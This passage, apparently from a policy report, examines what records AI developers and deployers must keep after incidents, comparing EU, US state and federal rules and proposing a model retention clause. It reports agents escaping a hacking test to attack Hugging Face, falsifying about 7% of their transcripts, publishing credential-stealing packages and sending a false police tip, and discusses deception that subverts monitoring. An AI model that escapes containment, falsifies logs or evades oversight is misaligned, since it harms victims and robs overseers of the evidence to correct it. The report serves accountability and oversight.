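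| Within 24 hours | Freeze the model version, with its settings and inference software | Developer and cloud provider |
| Hours 24–72 | List what is missing and why; collect signed accounts from staff; place a full copy with the outside custodian | The deployer, with an outside observer |

Freezing a version means nobody may change or delete it. Customers can stop using it, and the developer can release a corrected version under a new number while the old one goes into storage.

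Emergency repairs are the main threat to the evidence. OpenAI, for example, erased the agents' messages when it rebuilt a damaged service. In the hospital case, engineers overwrote the system prompt on day 2, although they could have copied it first in seconds. Copying a server's 500-gigabyte disk over a one-gigabit network takes more than an hour, which is too long when doctors cannot open drug charts. Engineers can usually restore the service on a spare machine and leave the failed one untouched. If there is no spare, the repair comes first, and a colleague writes down each change as the engineers make it.

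Some legal deadlines fall within the 72 hours. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California allows 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company that has already stopped deletion and made its copies can send a short first report without guessing at the cause.

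Many of these alarms will turn out to have nothing to do with AI, but keeping the records takes a few hours of staff time and very little storage. Someone outside the deployer, such as the hospitals' regulator, should decide when automatic deletion can start again.

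## What the law already requires to be kept

Until an incident happens, the deployer decides for itself what to delete and when. As of 5 December 2026, no AI law in Europe or the United States would have stopped it from erasing its agent's transcripts after 30 days. Legislators have passed several rules on AI records since 2024, but the strictest will not apply until December 2027. Most of the others oblige companies to report incidents without obliging them to keep the evidence. The main binding rules are these:

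| Rule | Whom it binds | Record | How long | Trigger | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, logs | Sellers and users of high-risk systems | Automatic logs under their control | At least 6 months | Every use | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, documentation | Sellers of high-risk systems | Design, tests, changes, quality procedures | 10 years | Putting the system on the market | Same dates |
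| EU AI Act, incident reports | Sellers of high-risk systems | Report to a national authority | No period | Death, serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice, same dates |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Their developers | File and report on each serious incident | No period in the Act; 5 years under a voluntary code | Serious incident | Since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
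| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Short incident report; full text of redacted documents | 5 years for the full text; nothing on incident evidence | Critical safety incident; publication | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Short incident report | Nothing on incident evidence | Critical safety incident | From January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Incident report; annual independent audit | Nothing on incident evidence | Critical safety incident; each year | Enacted 2026; audits start in January 2027 or later |
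| California employment rules | Employers | Data from automated hiring and promotion tools | 4 years | Every use | Since October 2025 |
| EU event data recorders | Carmakers | Seconds of driving data around a crash | Stays in the car | Crash | All new cars since July 2024 |
| German Road Traffic Act | Automated cars | Time and place of each handover between driver and system | 6 months, or 3 years after an accident | Every handover | Since 2017 |

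### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

Under the AI Act, the company that sells the agent to hospitals, the deployer in the hospital case, would instead be the "provider" of an AI system, and the hospitals would be its "deployers". The developer would be the provider of a general-purpose model and would have separate duties.

High-risk systems must log events automatically throughout their lifetime. These are systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, or used for a purpose on the Act's list, such as screening job applicants or running a water supply. The seller and the users must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, unless another law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise.

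The Act specifies little about what the logs must contain, beyond events that help people identify risks and monitor the system. It lists specific entries only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition from street cameras: when each search started and ended, the database it used, the input that produced a match, and who checked the result. The seller of a maintenance agent could argue that a list of timestamped commands was enough, which would leave an investigator with no record of what the agent had read.

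Under the more demanding ten-year duty, the seller must keep a technical description of the system, test reports signed and dated by the responsible staff, and an account of the changes it makes over the system's life. Each EU country must also decide how to keep these documents available if the company goes bankrupt, which removes one danger of leaving records with the company.

These requirements were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on sale by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The EU also postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so no system will count as high-risk or be subject to the incident-reporting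 duty until those dates.

Once that duty applies, a seller will usually have 15 days to report a serious incident, but ten if somebody has died and two if critical infrastructure has suffered a serious and irreversible disruption. It must then investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

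This ban covers only changes made as part of an investigation. The deployer's engineers overwrote the system prompt on day 2 to get the hospitals running, and a lawyer would call that a repair. Even in an investigation, the company only has to inform the authorities before making the change. It doesn't have to wait for an answer or make a copy, so an email sent an hour earlier would be enough.

### The EU's rules for the most capable models

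Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as having "systemic risk", to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Eleven deaths that a model indirectly led to would qualify as a serious incident, so the developer in the hospital case would probably have to report them even though nobody counts the agent as a high-risk system.

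The Act sets no period for keeping the incident file, but developers that signed the voluntary code of practice must keep the information they gather about a serious incident for at least five years. This information should cover the chain of events, the inputs and outputs that led to the harm, the root cause, and any pattern of near misses.

Of the AI rules now in force, this one comes closest to what an accident investigator would ask for, but it covers only what the developer gathers after learning of an incident. In the hospital case, the developer doesn't learn of the incident until day 38, when the transcripts from the night of the outage are already gone.

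### The "forensic gap" in American state laws

California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers, meaning those that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties and must publish a framework explaining their safety standards. The hospital agent's deployer doesn't train models, so none of these laws would bind it.

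An incident report under California's SB 53 can be very short. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, published with the institute's proposals for amending SB 53, the report must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain" description. Updating the report is optional. Large developers must also send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but they choose which assessments to carry out, so those that do fewer have less to report.

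SB 53 sets one retention period. If a developer redacts a document that it must publish, such as a safety framework, it must keep the full text for five years. The law sets no retention period for the transcripts of a fatal incident.

LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, argues that the state laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. The OpenAI case supports this argument. The outside investigators needed three visits to discover the falsified transcripts, and a state official with a one-paragraph description could not have found them.

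A company that has just reported a serious incident should expect a lawsuit and must therefore preserve its evidence, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. But that duty comes too late for records the company has already deleted on schedule.

The law firm Akerman compares Illinois's SB 315 to federal securities law because both require companies to disclose information and leave the public to judge it. But securities law also requires firms to keep records. Brokers must keep their business messages for years, and auditors of listed companies must keep their working papers for seven. Illinois's annual audit might partly make up for the lack of similar rules in SB 315, since auditors will want to see records, but they will arrive too late to see a transcript that was deleted after 30 days.

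New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that required developers to keep test records while a model was in use and for five years afterward, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. The text that replaced it in 2026 closely follows California's law and drops that requirement.

### Why OpenAI told Brussels about Hugging Face

A developer that has kept every record may still not have to report an incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies the three state laws to the attack on Hugging Face. The laws share one definition of a "critical safety incident", and three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. The attack injured nobody and caused limited financial loss.

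The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to bring it out, and it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought that the agents' conduct might count as this kind of deception, although the agents may simply have used every available means to finish their task. The condition about testing was arguably met, because the test measured hacking skills and nobody had designed it to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena considered the risk condition the hardest to satisfy, since the attack fell far short of mass injury.

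They wrote in July 2026, before the investigators reported false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. That finding strengthens the case for deception but does little to show a greater risk of catastrophe. It is also unclear whether the research model behind most of the attack was large enough to count as a frontier model, because OpenAI has not published how much computing power was used to train it.

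The fourth category creates a circular problem. A developer often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or what the episode implies about future risk, until somebody has investigated. Arnold and Llerena argue that reports exist to produce this information, so the law should not make a company's duty to report depend on already having it. Without a retention duty the problem is worse, because a developer that has erased the transcripts may never be able to show that the incident qualified.

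OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the attack, but LawAI doubts that it was clearly required to. The Act's definition of a serious incident was written before the rules on general-purpose models and fits them badly. The only part that plausibly covers the attack is "serious harm to property", which lawyers tend to read as physical damage. The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice both extend the definition to include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, but neither text binds a court.

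A second difficulty was that the Act covers models on the EU market, and the main attacker was an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran a minority of the agents, went on public sale on 9 July, while the attack was under way. In LawAI's reading, GPT-5.6 Sol brought the incident within the Act, and a useful report then had to cover the internal model too. An attack by internal models alone might not trigger the reporting duty at all.

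OpenAI's other incidents suggest that much depends on what a company chooses to report. In May 2026, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this. It also has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

### Recorders in cars

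In road transport, EU law has required every new car to have an *event data recorder* since July 2024. The device stores a few seconds of data around a crash, such as speed and braking. To protect privacy, it may not store anything that identifies the car or its owner. US law does not require the recorders, but nearly all new cars have one, and a federal standard specifies what it must record. If the airbags deploy, the device must lock the record so that later data cannot overwrite it.

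These recorders suit crashes that human drivers cause. Uber's test car in Tempe first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, while the American standard required five seconds of data before a crash. A 2024 rule lengthens this to 20 seconds for later models. Even a 20-second recording would show the car's speed and braking but not how the software's classification of the pedestrian changed.

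Germany's rule for automated cars is closer to what an AI agent needs. The car stores the time and position whenever control passes between the driver and the system, so a court can work out which of them was driving. The holder of the data must delete it after six months to protect drivers' privacy. If the car was in an accident, the period is three years, and victims don't have to request the extension. This works because people notice a car crash at once, but an agent's error may go unnoticed until the six months are over.

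### Guidance from the US government

US federal officials have so far relied on guidance and voluntary commitments. Many of the documents use the term "Super Intelligence", which the president ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to use for all AI.

The memorandum that Attorney General Todd Blanche issued on 3 December 2026 bears most directly on records. It sets out how federal prosecutors should judge a company's compliance programme when they are investigating a crime that may involve its AI. The Department of Justice (2026) presented it as a way to make prosecutors' decisions more predictable. The memorandum creates no new obligations, but prosecutors are to examine a company's choice to use zero data retention. Robinson reports that they are to ask whether it was reasonable given the risks, whether the company kept other evidence, and whether it could preserve evidence once an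 investigation began.

Good records can benefit a company. Prosecutors may give it credit for a sensible programme that failed to prevent a crime, and Smalley reports that detecting a problem early enough to fix and report it counts strongly in its favour. Without logs, a company is unlikely to detect much. But poor controls do not usually prove criminal intent, as Robinson notes, so a company that fears what its logs would reveal might still prefer to have none. The memorandum also leaves open how prosecutors will treat a company that deleted data to comply with privacy law. The memorandum matters only when a federal prosecutor is already considering the company's conduct, so it would not help the five health ministries or the families in a civil case.

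In October 2026 the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary advice for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. One of its ten practices is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), this includes tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did, and a root cause analysis. Developers should also verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. OpenAI had restarted its hacking tests in July only two days after discovering an intrusion into one of its services.

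The guidance focuses on "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. The hospital outage might not be one, because the deployer had given the agent permission to install fixes unsupervised. The practices are written mainly for developers but may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. A separate publication, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas that still need work.

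The White House task force on AI has also said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and has put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process. Developers can disclose only the incidents they detect, and detection can be slow. Hoefer describes a model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 while Anthropic was testing it. Anthropic discovered the tip in late September and told the police in early October. A developer that deleted its transcripts after 30 days would no longer have had the record by then.

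The Justice Department's memorandum also cites the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. Smalley reports that the memorandum cites the accord in saying that companies should have rigorous internal controls, so that their technology works as planned and they find and fix problems quickly. Prosecutors may therefore give the accord some weight, although Robinson treats its role in their reviews of companies as an open question.

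The FRONTIER Act, one of several AI bills before Congress, would require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. A bipartisan group of House members introduced it in July 2026. Loss of control over a model would count as an incident even if it harmed nobody, so the bill would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face. As introduced, it specifies little about what a report must contain and gives officials no power to demand documents. It would also override the state laws on incident reporting, so federal law would have the same forensic gap that those laws have now.

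### The hospital case after seven months

Suppose nobody had connected the outage with the agent for seven months, until about day 213, so no lawyer's letter or court order had stopped the deletions. The next table compares the law of December 2026 with a more favourable case, in which all five countries are in the EU and the rules for high-risk systems already apply to the agent.

| Record | Law of December 2026 | With the EU's high-risk rules |
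|---|---|---|
| Transcripts from the night of the outage | No duty; gone after 30 days | Lawfully gone; six months ended about day 182 |
| Transcript of the near miss on day −36 | No duty; gone on day −6 | Lawfully gone; six months ended about day 146 |
| Cloud provider's connection logs | No fixed period; gone after 14 days | The same, because the cloud provider neither sells nor uses the agent |
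| Model weights | No duty to keep them | No duty to keep them |
| Old system prompt and settings | No duty to keep them | Ten years for a description of the change, but perhaps not the old text |
| Reasons for dropping the approval step | No duty to record them | Ten years for the change and its test reports; no duty to record objections |
| Technician's email | No duty to keep it | The company must collect and document such reports, with no fixed period |
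| Developer's incident file | Five years, if the developer signed the code | The same |

Under the stricter rules, an inquiry could examine signed test reports and would learn that the deployer had removed the approval step. It still could not find out what the agent had read on day 0, whether the agent had ignored a warning, or who had objected to the change.

Even this assumes that the agent is a high-risk system, which is doubtful. The Act's list covers AI that serves as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or utilities, and a hospital's servers do not clearly belong to any of these. The Act's preamble also excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. An agent that finds security flaws and installs fixes is close to that description, and its seller would argue that the exclusion applies.

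European cybersecurity rules may apply instead, because the deployer looks like a "managed service provider", a company that runs other organisations' computer systems. Since 2024, EU law has required such providers to keep and back up their security logs for a period they set themselves, so the law might allow 14 days.

The AI Act requires the retention period to suit the system's purpose, so regulators could ask for more than six months when a system's failures can kill patients. But once six months have passed, data protection lawyers may advise the company that it no longer has a good reason to hold patients' details, in which case the company will delete everything as soon as the legal minimum has passed.

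## Which duties could be imposed before a disaster

A law requiring AI companies to keep everything would conflict with privacy law, and inspectors could not tell whether companies were complying. It would close most of these gaps in theory, but a retention duty has to work through years without a disaster, when the people who must follow it have other work to do.

### Five tests

*Cost* includes storage, searching and staff time. Text logs and model weights are cheap to store, so cost alone seldom rules out a duty.

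A duty is *checkable* if an inspector can find a breach before an accident exposes it. A duty to sign a record for every change to an agent's permissions would be checkable, because the inspector could compare the records with the scaffold's list of changes. A duty to document all significant safety concerns would not be, because an inspector can't see a concern that nobody wrote down.

A duty to keep records can conflict with patients' privacy, the security of model weights or trade secrets. Often the problem is who can read the records, which encryption or a neutral custodian can address. Sometimes the problem is collecting the data at all. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a law that made phone and internet companies store data about nearly everyone's communications for between six months and two years.

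*Incentive* matters because people tend not to write records that could convict them. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which argues that frontier developers should document their safety work comprehensively, calls this "strategic overlooking" and credits nuclear power's governance rules with preventing it. In September 2026 senators from both parties pressed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Liability would give companies more reason to prevent harm, but also more reason to leave no record of what they knew. Monroy describes an opposing incentive in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*. Jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable, so a company needs documents to show that it had controls. That incentive is much stronger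 if the law also punishes a missing record.

A law imposing these duties might fail to pass or be struck down in court. The law firm Spencer Fane's briefing *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* describes a federal proposal that would override state laws on frontier AI safety for three years, so Congress might suspend a state's strong retention duty. But in 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules, including written notice whenever a model gets around security controls, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.

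### Twelve duties, sorted

In the table, a high-risk agent is one that can change a critical system, such as a hospital's login servers, without a person's approval. An action log lists the agent's commands, with times, versions and permissions, but not the text it read.

| Duty | Cost | Can an inspector check it? | Conflict | Incentive to avoid it | Obstacles | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
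| Action logs for high-risk agents | Low | Yes, by asking for old entries | Slight | Low; software writes them | EU rules delayed; no US rule | Feasible now |
| Snapshots of released models | Low | Yes, by loading one | Theft | Low | Few | Feasible now |
| Release and permission decisions | Staff time | Yes, against the list of changes | Trade secrets | High | Fear of lawsuits | Feasible now |
| Witness protection | Very low | Partly, by reading contracts | Trade secrets | Quiet retaliation | Lobbying over who qualifies | Feasible now |
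| Full transcripts of high-risk agents | Low | Yes | Patients' data | Moderate | Data protection law | If encrypted, with limited access |
| Snapshots of internal models | Low | Only if the regulator knows they exist | Theft of the strongest models | High | Secrecy | If developers must register them |
| Outside custody of copies | Moderate | Yes | Theft; trade secrets | Low | Who pays | If no custodian can read them alone |
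| Near-miss reports | Low | Poorly | Slight | High | Unclear definitions | If reporting carries some protection |
| Stopping deletion | Low | Yes, by a drill | Privacy, for a limited time | High | Who decides that it has started | Only after a trigger |
| Investigators' access to models and training data | High | No | Severe | High | Trade secrets | Only after a trigger |
| Long retention of all user chats | Moderate | Yes | Severe | Low | Courts and public opinion | Not feasible |
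| Complete copies of training data | Moderate | Partly | Copyright; privacy | High | Orders to delete | Not feasible |

A duty to keep decision records is a borderline case, because managers have strong reasons to write the records vaguely. The duty is still feasible because an inspector can at least check whether a record exists.

Internal models are harder to cover because a regulator cannot request a snapshot of a model it does not know exists. The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill on incident reporting, would create a public registry of large frontier developers and require them to disclose their owners, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. That registry would list companies, not models, so inspectors would also need a confidential list of every internal model that runs agents with tools, with a hash of its weights. They could compare this list with the developer's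 computing bills to look for omissions.

A duty to keep complete training data fails mainly because the law sometimes requires developers to destroy some of it. A duty to keep dataset lists, grader code and a sample of training transcripts would pass all five tests reasonably well.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The closest precedent for a large new recording duty comes from the stock market. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged, with the Dow Jones down about 9% at its lowest point, then regained much of the loss within minutes. Regulators took nearly five months to publish an explanation, partly because no single record showed every order on every exchange.

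The SEC adopted a rule in 2012 requiring the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, and approved their plan for it in 2016. The exchanges then replaced their first contractor. Brokers began sending data in June 2020, ten years after the crash the system was meant to explain.

In 2016 the SEC expected the Consolidated Audit Trail to cost $55.8 million a year, but its 2025 budget was over $248 million, according to Katten's *The CAT's Ninth Life* (2026), a law firm's analysis. A long dispute over who should pay went to court. A federal appeals court struck down the funding model, and the SEC then relaxed some requirements to save money, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* (2025). The exchanges approved a budget of roughly $156 million for 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* (2026). XBRL International's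 *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports that further changes in March 2026 cut the amount of data the system must retain.

The dispute over privacy lasted as long. The 2016 plan would have collected investors' names, addresses, dates of birth and Social Security numbers so that regulators could see who was behind each order. The SEC dropped the most sensitive items in stages, and its chairman, Paul Atkins, wrote in a 2026 letter reproduced by Markets Media that it had eliminated the reporting of personally identifiable information. In July 2026, an inquiry into leaked SEC case files gave the American Securities Association, a trade group, new grounds to demand that the SEC remove retail investors' identifiers too, according to *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (Randall, 2026).

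In April 2026 the SEC asked the public whether it should scrap the system and develop a different one, as Katten reports. SIFMA, the main lobby group for securities firms, wanted the SEC to fund the system out of its own budget (*It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*). In November the SEC proposed a similar plan, under which it would take over the system from 29 exchanges and associations and fund it with money from Congress. It is accepting comments until 25 January 2027 (Legis1, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*, 2026).

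The audit trail supports most of the sorting. Its problems arose where the table suggests they would, over personal data and over who pays for a central store. Under this sorting, companies would therefore keep the transcripts they make, with only encrypted copies held elsewhere, and a regulator would receive only hashes. Keeping their own logs also spares companies the hardest part of the audit trail, which was getting hundreds of firms to send the same data in the same format to one database.

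The SEC's cost estimate was too low by a factor of about 4.4, so the earlier estimate of $1.2 million a year for a service handling a trillion tokens a day may also be too low. If it were wrong by the same factor, the true cost would be $5.3 million a year, which is still under 1.5% of such a service's revenue. The ten-year delay is more worrying, because a government that waits for an AI disaster before writing its rule may not have working records in time for the next one.

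### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT output that it would otherwise delete. *The New York Times* and other publishers, which were suing the company over copyright, argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might delete the evidence.

OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, but the order required it to keep conversations that users around the world had told it to delete, including some about illnesses or marriages. The order covered free and paid personal accounts, small-team accounts and ordinary API use. It exempted the versions for large companies and universities, as well as customers with zero data retention, so users with less bargaining power got less privacy protection. One user asked to intervene, complaining of a nationwide mass surveillance programme.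 Wang denied his request, and in June a district judge upheld her preservation order.

OpenAI and the publishers later agreed to end the duty to keep new chats, and Wang approved their agreement in October. The duty had ended on 26 September, after about four and a half months. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, along with later chats from accounts that the publishers had flagged.

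This was a preservation order in a single lawsuit, and the court could end it when the parties agreed on something narrower. A standing duty to keep every chat for years would have no such end, and the archive would attract other uses. In January 2026, a judge upheld a separate order requiring OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Divorce lawyers and police could also seek chats from the archive.

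The 20 million chats were a sample, and a sample is usually enough to estimate how often something happens. Developers already keep flagged chats for up to two years, and a law could make that compulsory. Without blanket retention, investigators would still lose individual chats that no filter flagged, such as one in which somebody planned an attack. That loss matters, but it is probably worth accepting.

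### Freezing records after a near miss

On 3 August 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of fourteen other states asked OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack on Hugging Face. Their letter lists eleven kinds of material, including everything about the unreleased model, earlier intrusions by OpenAI's agents, the notes that agents left for later versions of themselves, and any complaint or recommendation about safeguards. They warned of court sanctions if the company lets material disappear, and demanded that no employee be punished for whistleblowing.

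The list is good, but it came late. By then, OpenAI had known for two weeks that its agents were probably responsible, and it had wiped their earlier messages from the live service four weeks earlier. Getting the records took even longer. Alabama, one of the fifteen states, issued a subpoena three weeks after the letter (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). Representative Greg Casar had also asked for the logs, and after OpenAI's reply of 31 August he complained that the company had not released them.

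Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would turn this kind of request into a legal duty. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act, and the company would then have to preserve the model's weights and *telemetry*, the data that a running system reports about itself. Disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day. The eleven deaths in the hospital case would exceed the bill's threshold of ten, but the duty starts only with the Secretary's order, and nobody suspected the agent until day 24. The bill also covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology, which would exclude the deployer unless it were very large.

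The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, and the Hugging Face attack began during such testing. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents escaped, because the bill defines structured testing as taking place in a controlled environment.

An event would be a faster trigger than an official's decision. Ortega (2025), in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, suggests one for national security risks. Before releasing a frontier system, the company would write a structured argument, made up of specific claims, that the system is safe. Anything that weakens a claim would count as an incident, and the company would have to tell the government within 24 hours.

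The same idea would work for the hospital agent. Suppose the deployer had claimed in writing that a technician could undo any fix within ten minutes. The lockout on day −36 lasted twenty minutes, so the claim would have failed that day and deletion would have stopped. The deployer would then have kept its transcripts back to day −66, covering the switch to the newer model on day −60 and the removal of the approval step on day −44. However, a company writes its own claims and will prefer vague ones, so a regulator would have to reject any claim without a number.

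### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, published seven recommendations in September 2026. Zaheed Kara wrote them up in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, largely in response to Hugging Face. California officials had said that the attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The EU received a report, but its rules do not require an independent investigation, or require developers to share the lessons routinely. Kara recommends that lawmakers:

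- extend mandatory reporting to near misses
- include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions
- specify what data frontier developers must preserve
- test safe harbours that encourage early and candid reports
- require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and spread the lessons across the industry

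Most of the other recommendations depend on the fifth, because investigators and developers can do little without logs. The recommendation on internal use would cover the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Reliable attribution could have shortened the 24 days a hospital technician took to connect the outage with the agent. But the recommendations are aimed at frontier developers, and the company with the most to explain in the hospital case is a deployer. A requirement to record specified data would need to apply to deployers of high-risk agents as well.

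A *safe harbour* is a rule that protects people from some legal consequences if they do what the law wants, in this case reporting. Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create one. Developers of designated models would have seven days to report certain dangerous behaviours and capabilities, and near misses that caused no harm only because of luck or someone else's actions. Nobody could use the report in court against the developer, and no government could base enforcement on it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. Lawsuits and prosecutions over the underlying event could still proceed with independently obtained evidence.

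That last exception is sound, but it works only if the independent evidence survives, and the bill does not require developers to keep any. A company could report a near miss and then delete its transcripts on schedule, leaving investigators with a report they are not allowed to use and no logs to replace it. A safe harbour should therefore protect only companies that preserved the relevant records before they reported.

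Safe harbours also have principled opponents. Zephyr Teachout, in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), argues that the industry's proposals would free AI companies from ordinary law by giving them antitrust immunity and their own regulator and by overriding state rules. Kolt and colleagues favour liability safe harbours because, without them, developers hesitate to disclose what could hurt them in court. Teachout's worry is a good reason to keep the protection narrow. If it covers only the report, injured people lose only a document that would not have existed without the protection.

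Protection for individuals should be separate from protection for companies, because an engineer at the deployer may be willing to report a lockout that the company would prefer not to disclose. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary reporting programmes at the FAA, with different ones for groups such as pilots, technicians and air traffic controllers.

### Objections

**Small firms.** A draft federal statute by Dean Ball, a policy writer, applies transparency duties only to the largest AI developers, to spare small businesses and startups. That limit makes sense for duties that follow from training a frontier model, but less sense for logging, because a company of twelve people could run an agent that shuts down forty hospitals, and storing the agent's transcripts would cost very little. The main burden is the staff time for decision records, which a regulator could reduce by publishing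 free logging software and a one-page form. The duty could also depend on the agent's powers, so that a small firm whose agent only drafts emails would be exempt.

To limit surveillance, the duty would cover what agents do to critical systems, not what people type into chatbots. It would still record information about some people, such as technicians who instruct the hospital agent and patients whose names appear on a server. The law should bar employers from using the transcripts to discipline staff for anything unrelated to safety, and require a record each time someone opens one. Regulators lose data too, as the SEC's leaked files show, which is another reason to send them hashes instead of text.

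Keeping one more copy of a retired model, encrypted and offline, adds little risk of theft. The harder problem is that people may demand that the company destroy the model after a disaster. Destroying it would remove the risk of theft, but it would also eliminate the most important evidence. A government that wants a model destroyed should have to wait until investigators and courts have finished with it, or show a judge why it cannot wait.

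A health ministry cannot inspect a developer on another continent, but it can refuse to buy from one. A country can make the records a condition of selling high-risk agents on its territory, and require developers to deposit an encrypted snapshot with a neutral custodian before the first sale. Kolt and colleagues also suggest a bond, which developers would pay on joining a reporting scheme and get back in stages if they take part in good faith. The bond would give a foreign company with no local assets something to lose. These measures would not work on a developer whose model enters the country illegally or whose government forbids it to cooperate.

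The publisher of an openly released model cannot log what others do with downloaded copies, so the duty to keep records has to fall on whoever runs the agent, who must keep a copy of the exact version used. If an anonymous attacker runs an open model on a private machine, the evidence will be in the victim's and the cloud provider's network records, and the model's publisher will have little to add.

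Governments often exempt themselves from these duties. The EU's AI Act leaves out military and national security systems, and Lieu's thresholds depend on revenue, which a government department doesn't have. Placing the duty on suppliers would partly solve this. A U.S. Senate bill, for example, defines incidents for companies that provide frontier models to a federal department under contract. Records of a department's own decisions need a different custodian, such as a national archive or an auditor with cleared staff, who keeps them even when nobody outside may read them for years. Secrecy can justify a delay in opening a file, but it is hard to see how it justifies having no file. South Africa's burned records show that officials may destroy files when the decision is left to them.

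### A model clause and a drill

A clause of about 300 words could impose most of the feasible duties:

1. This section applies to anyone who operates an AI agent that can change a critical system without a person's approval. It also applies to a developer that tests an agent's ability to break into computers, even if the developer believes that the agent is isolated.
2. The operator must keep a log of every command that the agent sends, with the time, the model version and the permission used, for ten years, and the full transcript of every run for two years.
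3. The operator must keep every version of the agent's instructions, settings and software, and the developer must keep the weights of every model version, for ten years after its last use.
4. Nobody may widen an agent's permissions before a named person has signed a record of the decision, the reasons, the evidence and any objections.
5. The operator must encrypt the transcripts and may open them only for safety, security or an official investigation. It must send a hash of each day's records to the regulator.
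6. If an agent causes the loss of a critical service, or comes close, the operator must stop deleting related records within one hour and tell the developer, the cloud provider and affected customers, who must do the same until the regulator releases them.
7. An official investigator may copy any of these records. If a record is missing, a civil court may presume that it would have supported the injured person.
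8. No contract may stop anyone from giving information to an investigator.

The periods in paragraphs 2 and 3 are judgements, and a legislature could reasonably choose others. Writing them into a statute helps with European data protection law, which lets a company refuse to erase personal data that it has a legal duty to keep. Courts would still ask whether two years is proportionate, and the narrow scope in paragraph 1 is the best argument that it is. "Comes close" needs a definition, which could be the failure of one of the operator's written safety claims. The health ministries could put nearly all of this into their next purchasing contract without waiting for a legislature, but paragraph 7's presumption would need a statute.

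An inspector would test once a year, without warning, whether the records exist. The inspector would pick 60 run numbers at random from the past two years and give the operator a day to produce the transcripts. If 5% of the runs are missing, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% are missing, the chance falls to 45%, so the inspector should ask for more transcripts where patients' lives depend on the agent. Each transcript must match the hash that the regulator received on the day of the run. An outside engineer would then try to rebuild the system for one of the runs from the preserved snapshot and replay that run on a spare server.

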